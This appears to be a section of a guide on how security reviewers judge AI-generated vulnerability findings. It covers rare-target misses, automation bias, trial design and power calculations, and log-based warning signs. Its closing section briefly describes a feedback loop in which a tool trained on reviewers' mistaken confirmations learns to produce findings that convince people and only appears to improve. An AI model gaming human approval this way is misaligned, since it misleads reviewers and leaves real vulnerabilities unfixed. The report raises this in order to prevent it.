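The base rate may affect how people judge each case as well as how many of their verdicts are right. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported that people missed a much larger share of the targets in a simulated baggage search when targets were rare. The table compares their result with those of two later studies.

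| Study | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues, simulated baggage | 7% (in 50% of images) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections allowed | 10% (in 50%) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% (in 50%) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | 12% (in 50%) | 30% (in about 1%) |

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff let half of their 20 participants correct their previous answer. For those ten people, the rarity of targets no longer had a statistically significant effect on misses. Many had apparently seen the target but pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Ten people are too few to show that the effect had vanished, and Chen and Howe cite later work in which it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct their answers.

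The mammography study is the most realistic of the three. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had consented to the study, and none reported recognising an inserted case. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory session. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, although the difference was not significant. The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were part of a study, so the share of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings.

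Fleck and Mitroff also mention a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, is the best summary of the evidence. It found that rarity made people much more willing to answer "absent" but had no reliable effect on d'. The average shift in c was 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

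Some types of target may be much rarer than targets as a whole. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening phone game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A security team should therefore examine its errors by vulnerability type, because a reviewer who handles SQL injection well may still dismiss the only real timing attack that year.

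Reviewing a finding differs from all these searches because the tool has already pointed to the suspicious line. The reviewer classifies the finding, which may take half an hour, while a baggage screener searches an image in a few seconds. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification tasks the effect reverses when people receive no feedback. As real cases become rare, people count more borderline cases as real. With feedback after each case, they become stricter, as in the searches. A queue with few real findings could therefore make security reviewers dismiss real findings or confirm false ones, and nobody appears to have tested which happens.

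### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

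| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps may overstate the harm of wrong advice, because right advice could have raised the figures in the middle column. A fairer baseline is the same person's verdict before seeing the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* used that baseline for people reading X-ray images. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 (9.6 among students). *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for wrong computer advice in 6% of cases. In another study, cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated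 diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat.

Relevant training seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing realistic tasks. Many of the studies that found the bias paid online workers to judge things they didn't know or care about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

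Security reviewers can also often test a finding, while a radiologist can't confirm a tumour from the image alone, so their error rates may be lower than the radiologists' if they have time to run the test. But the phishing trial is still the closest comparison, and its analysts deferred heavily to wrong "harmless" verdicts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A review form that requires written evidence for a rejection but only one click for a confirmation will probably encourage false confirmations, so the form should require written evidence for both.

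### A trial of the explanation panel

In a simple trial of the panel proposed for the invoice finding, all reviewers would see each finding's type, path and code, but only the treatment group would see the panel. Before the trial, the team would use specialists and working attacks to determine which findings are real. The same model should write the explanations for both real and false findings, because handwritten ones might be unusually easy or hard to judge. Some real findings should have explanations that name the wrong cause, because such errors may lead reviewers to reject real findings.

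The team can randomise by reviewer or by finding.

| | By reviewer | By finding |
|---|---|---|
| What each person sees | The panel always or never | The panel on a random half of the findings |
| Advantage | Habits learned from the panel can't affect the comparison group | Differences between strict and lenient reviewers cancel out |
| Drawback | Needs more reviewers | A reviewer may start looking for other callers even without the panel |

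Randomising by reviewer is safer here, because the panel is meant to teach people what to check.

Both groups need the same mix of real and false findings. An even split measures both error rates most efficiently. But if only 20% of the team's usual findings are real, an even split may change how readily reviewers confirm findings. The comparison between groups would still be fair, but the error rates might differ from those in daily work. A team that wants realistic rates should use its usual mix, which requires a longer trial.

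The main outcome is the share of false findings that reviewers confirm. The team should also report d', c, the time per finding and the share of real findings that reviewers confirm. With ten findings of each kind, a reviewer may confirm all or none of one kind, which makes d' infinite. A common remedy, which Caruso and colleagues used, replaces rates of 0% and 100% with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of findings of that kind. For ten findings, these are 5% and 95%.

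If reviewers record a verdict before opening the panel, the tool can also log changes of mind, as Rajhans did. The log should show whether each change was from wrong to right or from right to wrong. But asking for a first verdict changes the design under test, so both groups would have to give one.

### How many findings the trial needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in false confirmations from 15% to 30%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it exists. The number of false findings for each group is

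n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.15, p₂ is 0.30, and p̄ is their average, 0.225. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Putting in the numbers gives

n = [1.96 × 0.591 + 0.84 × 0.581]² / 0.15² ≈ 120.4

so each group needs 121 judgements of false findings.

This assumes that all judgements are independent. If each reviewer judges ten false findings, a lenient reviewer will confirm several of them, and the ten judgements contain less information than ten from different people. For m judgements per reviewer with a correlation of ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many. With ten judgements and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and

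121 × 1.9 ≈ 230

The trial therefore needs 23 reviewers in each group, or 46 altogether. If each also judges ten real findings, for a total of 20, and spends half an hour on each, the trial takes 460 hours of reviewers' time. Randomising findings instead of reviewers would need only about 22 reviewers under the same assumptions, because each reviewer's leniency would affect both conditions.

Ignoring such correlations can make a result look statistically significant when it isn't. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code reviewers on eight cases with planted defects, running each case three times. One version found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. The difference was significant when the 24 runs were treated as independent (p = 0.017), but not after Kwon accounted for the repeated cases (p = 0.0625).

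The same problem arises if all 46 reviewers judge the same ten false findings. The trial would then show only how the panel works on those ten, and one unusual finding could decide the result. It is better to draw each reviewer's findings from a large pool, use the same pool for both groups, and account for differences among both reviewers and findings in the analysis.

A trial of this size is less sensitive to changes in false rejections. With 230 judgements of real findings per group, it could reliably detect a fall in correct confirmations from 90% to about 77%, but not to 85%. Detecting a rise from 90% to 95% would take about 830 judgements per group. If the team finds no significant change in false rejections, it should report the range of changes the trial can't rule out, because even a small increase could mean many missed vulnerabilities.

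### Warning signs in daily use

Even after a successful trial, reviewers may become less careful as they get used to the panel. The logs can't prove this, but they can contain the signs below. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to check what happened before reprimanding anyone.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts arrive faster than anyone could read the code | The reviewer knows the code or has seen a duplicate | Check which files the reviewer opened, and send a random sample of fast verdicts to blind second review |
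| The reviewer agrees with nearly every finding | Nearly all the findings are real | Compare the confirmed share with an independent estimate, and seed more false findings |
| The recorded reasons copy the explanation | The explanation is right, and copying saves time | Ask for a line of code or test result that the explanation does not contain |
| The reviewer never chooses "unsure" | The findings are easy | Look for confirmed findings where nobody checked who controls the input |
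| Verdicts change towards the end of the day | Harder findings come last | Shuffle the queue, and compare errors on seeded findings early and late in the day |

A reviewer who confirms nearly every finding may be making many errors. If a reviewer confirms 48 of 50 findings and only about 30 are real, at least about 18 of the confirmations are wrong.

Seeded findings measure a team's error rate more precisely than one reviewer's. If a reviewer confirms three of 20 seeded false findings, the measured error rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. An individual pass mark based on so few findings will mostly reward luck. Combining the results of ten reviewers gives a useful monthly error rate for the interface.

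### Limiting the workload

According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, high workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely. Attention can also lapse when people aren't rushed. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to moments when people's thoughts had drifted. Their 60 participants came from the general population and searched simple displays, so the results can't be used to set a limit for security analysts.

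No study provides a safe number of findings per day, but a team can base its initial limit on the time a proper review takes. At half an hour each, six hours allow 12 findings, one of which could be a seed. If 30 arrive each day, reviewers need help or a better filter, because reviewing them all in six hours would leave only 12 minutes for each. The team can lower the limit if errors on seeded findings rise late in the day. Reviewers should also be able to reopen a verdict they have just given, since some of Fleck and Mitroff's participants noticed their mistakes a moment too late.

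### Using verdicts as training data

Vendors and security teams may want to train a tool on reviewers' verdicts. In the panel example, reviewers confirmed 430 findings, of which 240 were false, so 56% of the training examples labeled "real vulnerability" would be wrong. The tool would learn to produce findings that convince reviewers, and their later confirmations would make it appear to have improved.

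*Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes such a feedback loop in medicine, where clinicians accept wrong recommendations and the system then learns from those errors. The size of this effect for code findings is unknown, but a team can avoid much of the risk by training only on verdicts that a working attack or a blind second review supports, and by leaving out "unsure" and "accepted risk" verdicts. The team should also record whether the reviewer had seen the explanation and the confidence score.

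Training only on reproduced attacks also has a drawback. The training data would contain many memory errors that crash a program and few authorisation errors, so the tool might learn to miss authorisation errors. The team therefore needs specialists to settle some of the hard cases. It should also set aside settled findings of every type, never train the tool on them, and use them to test each new version.
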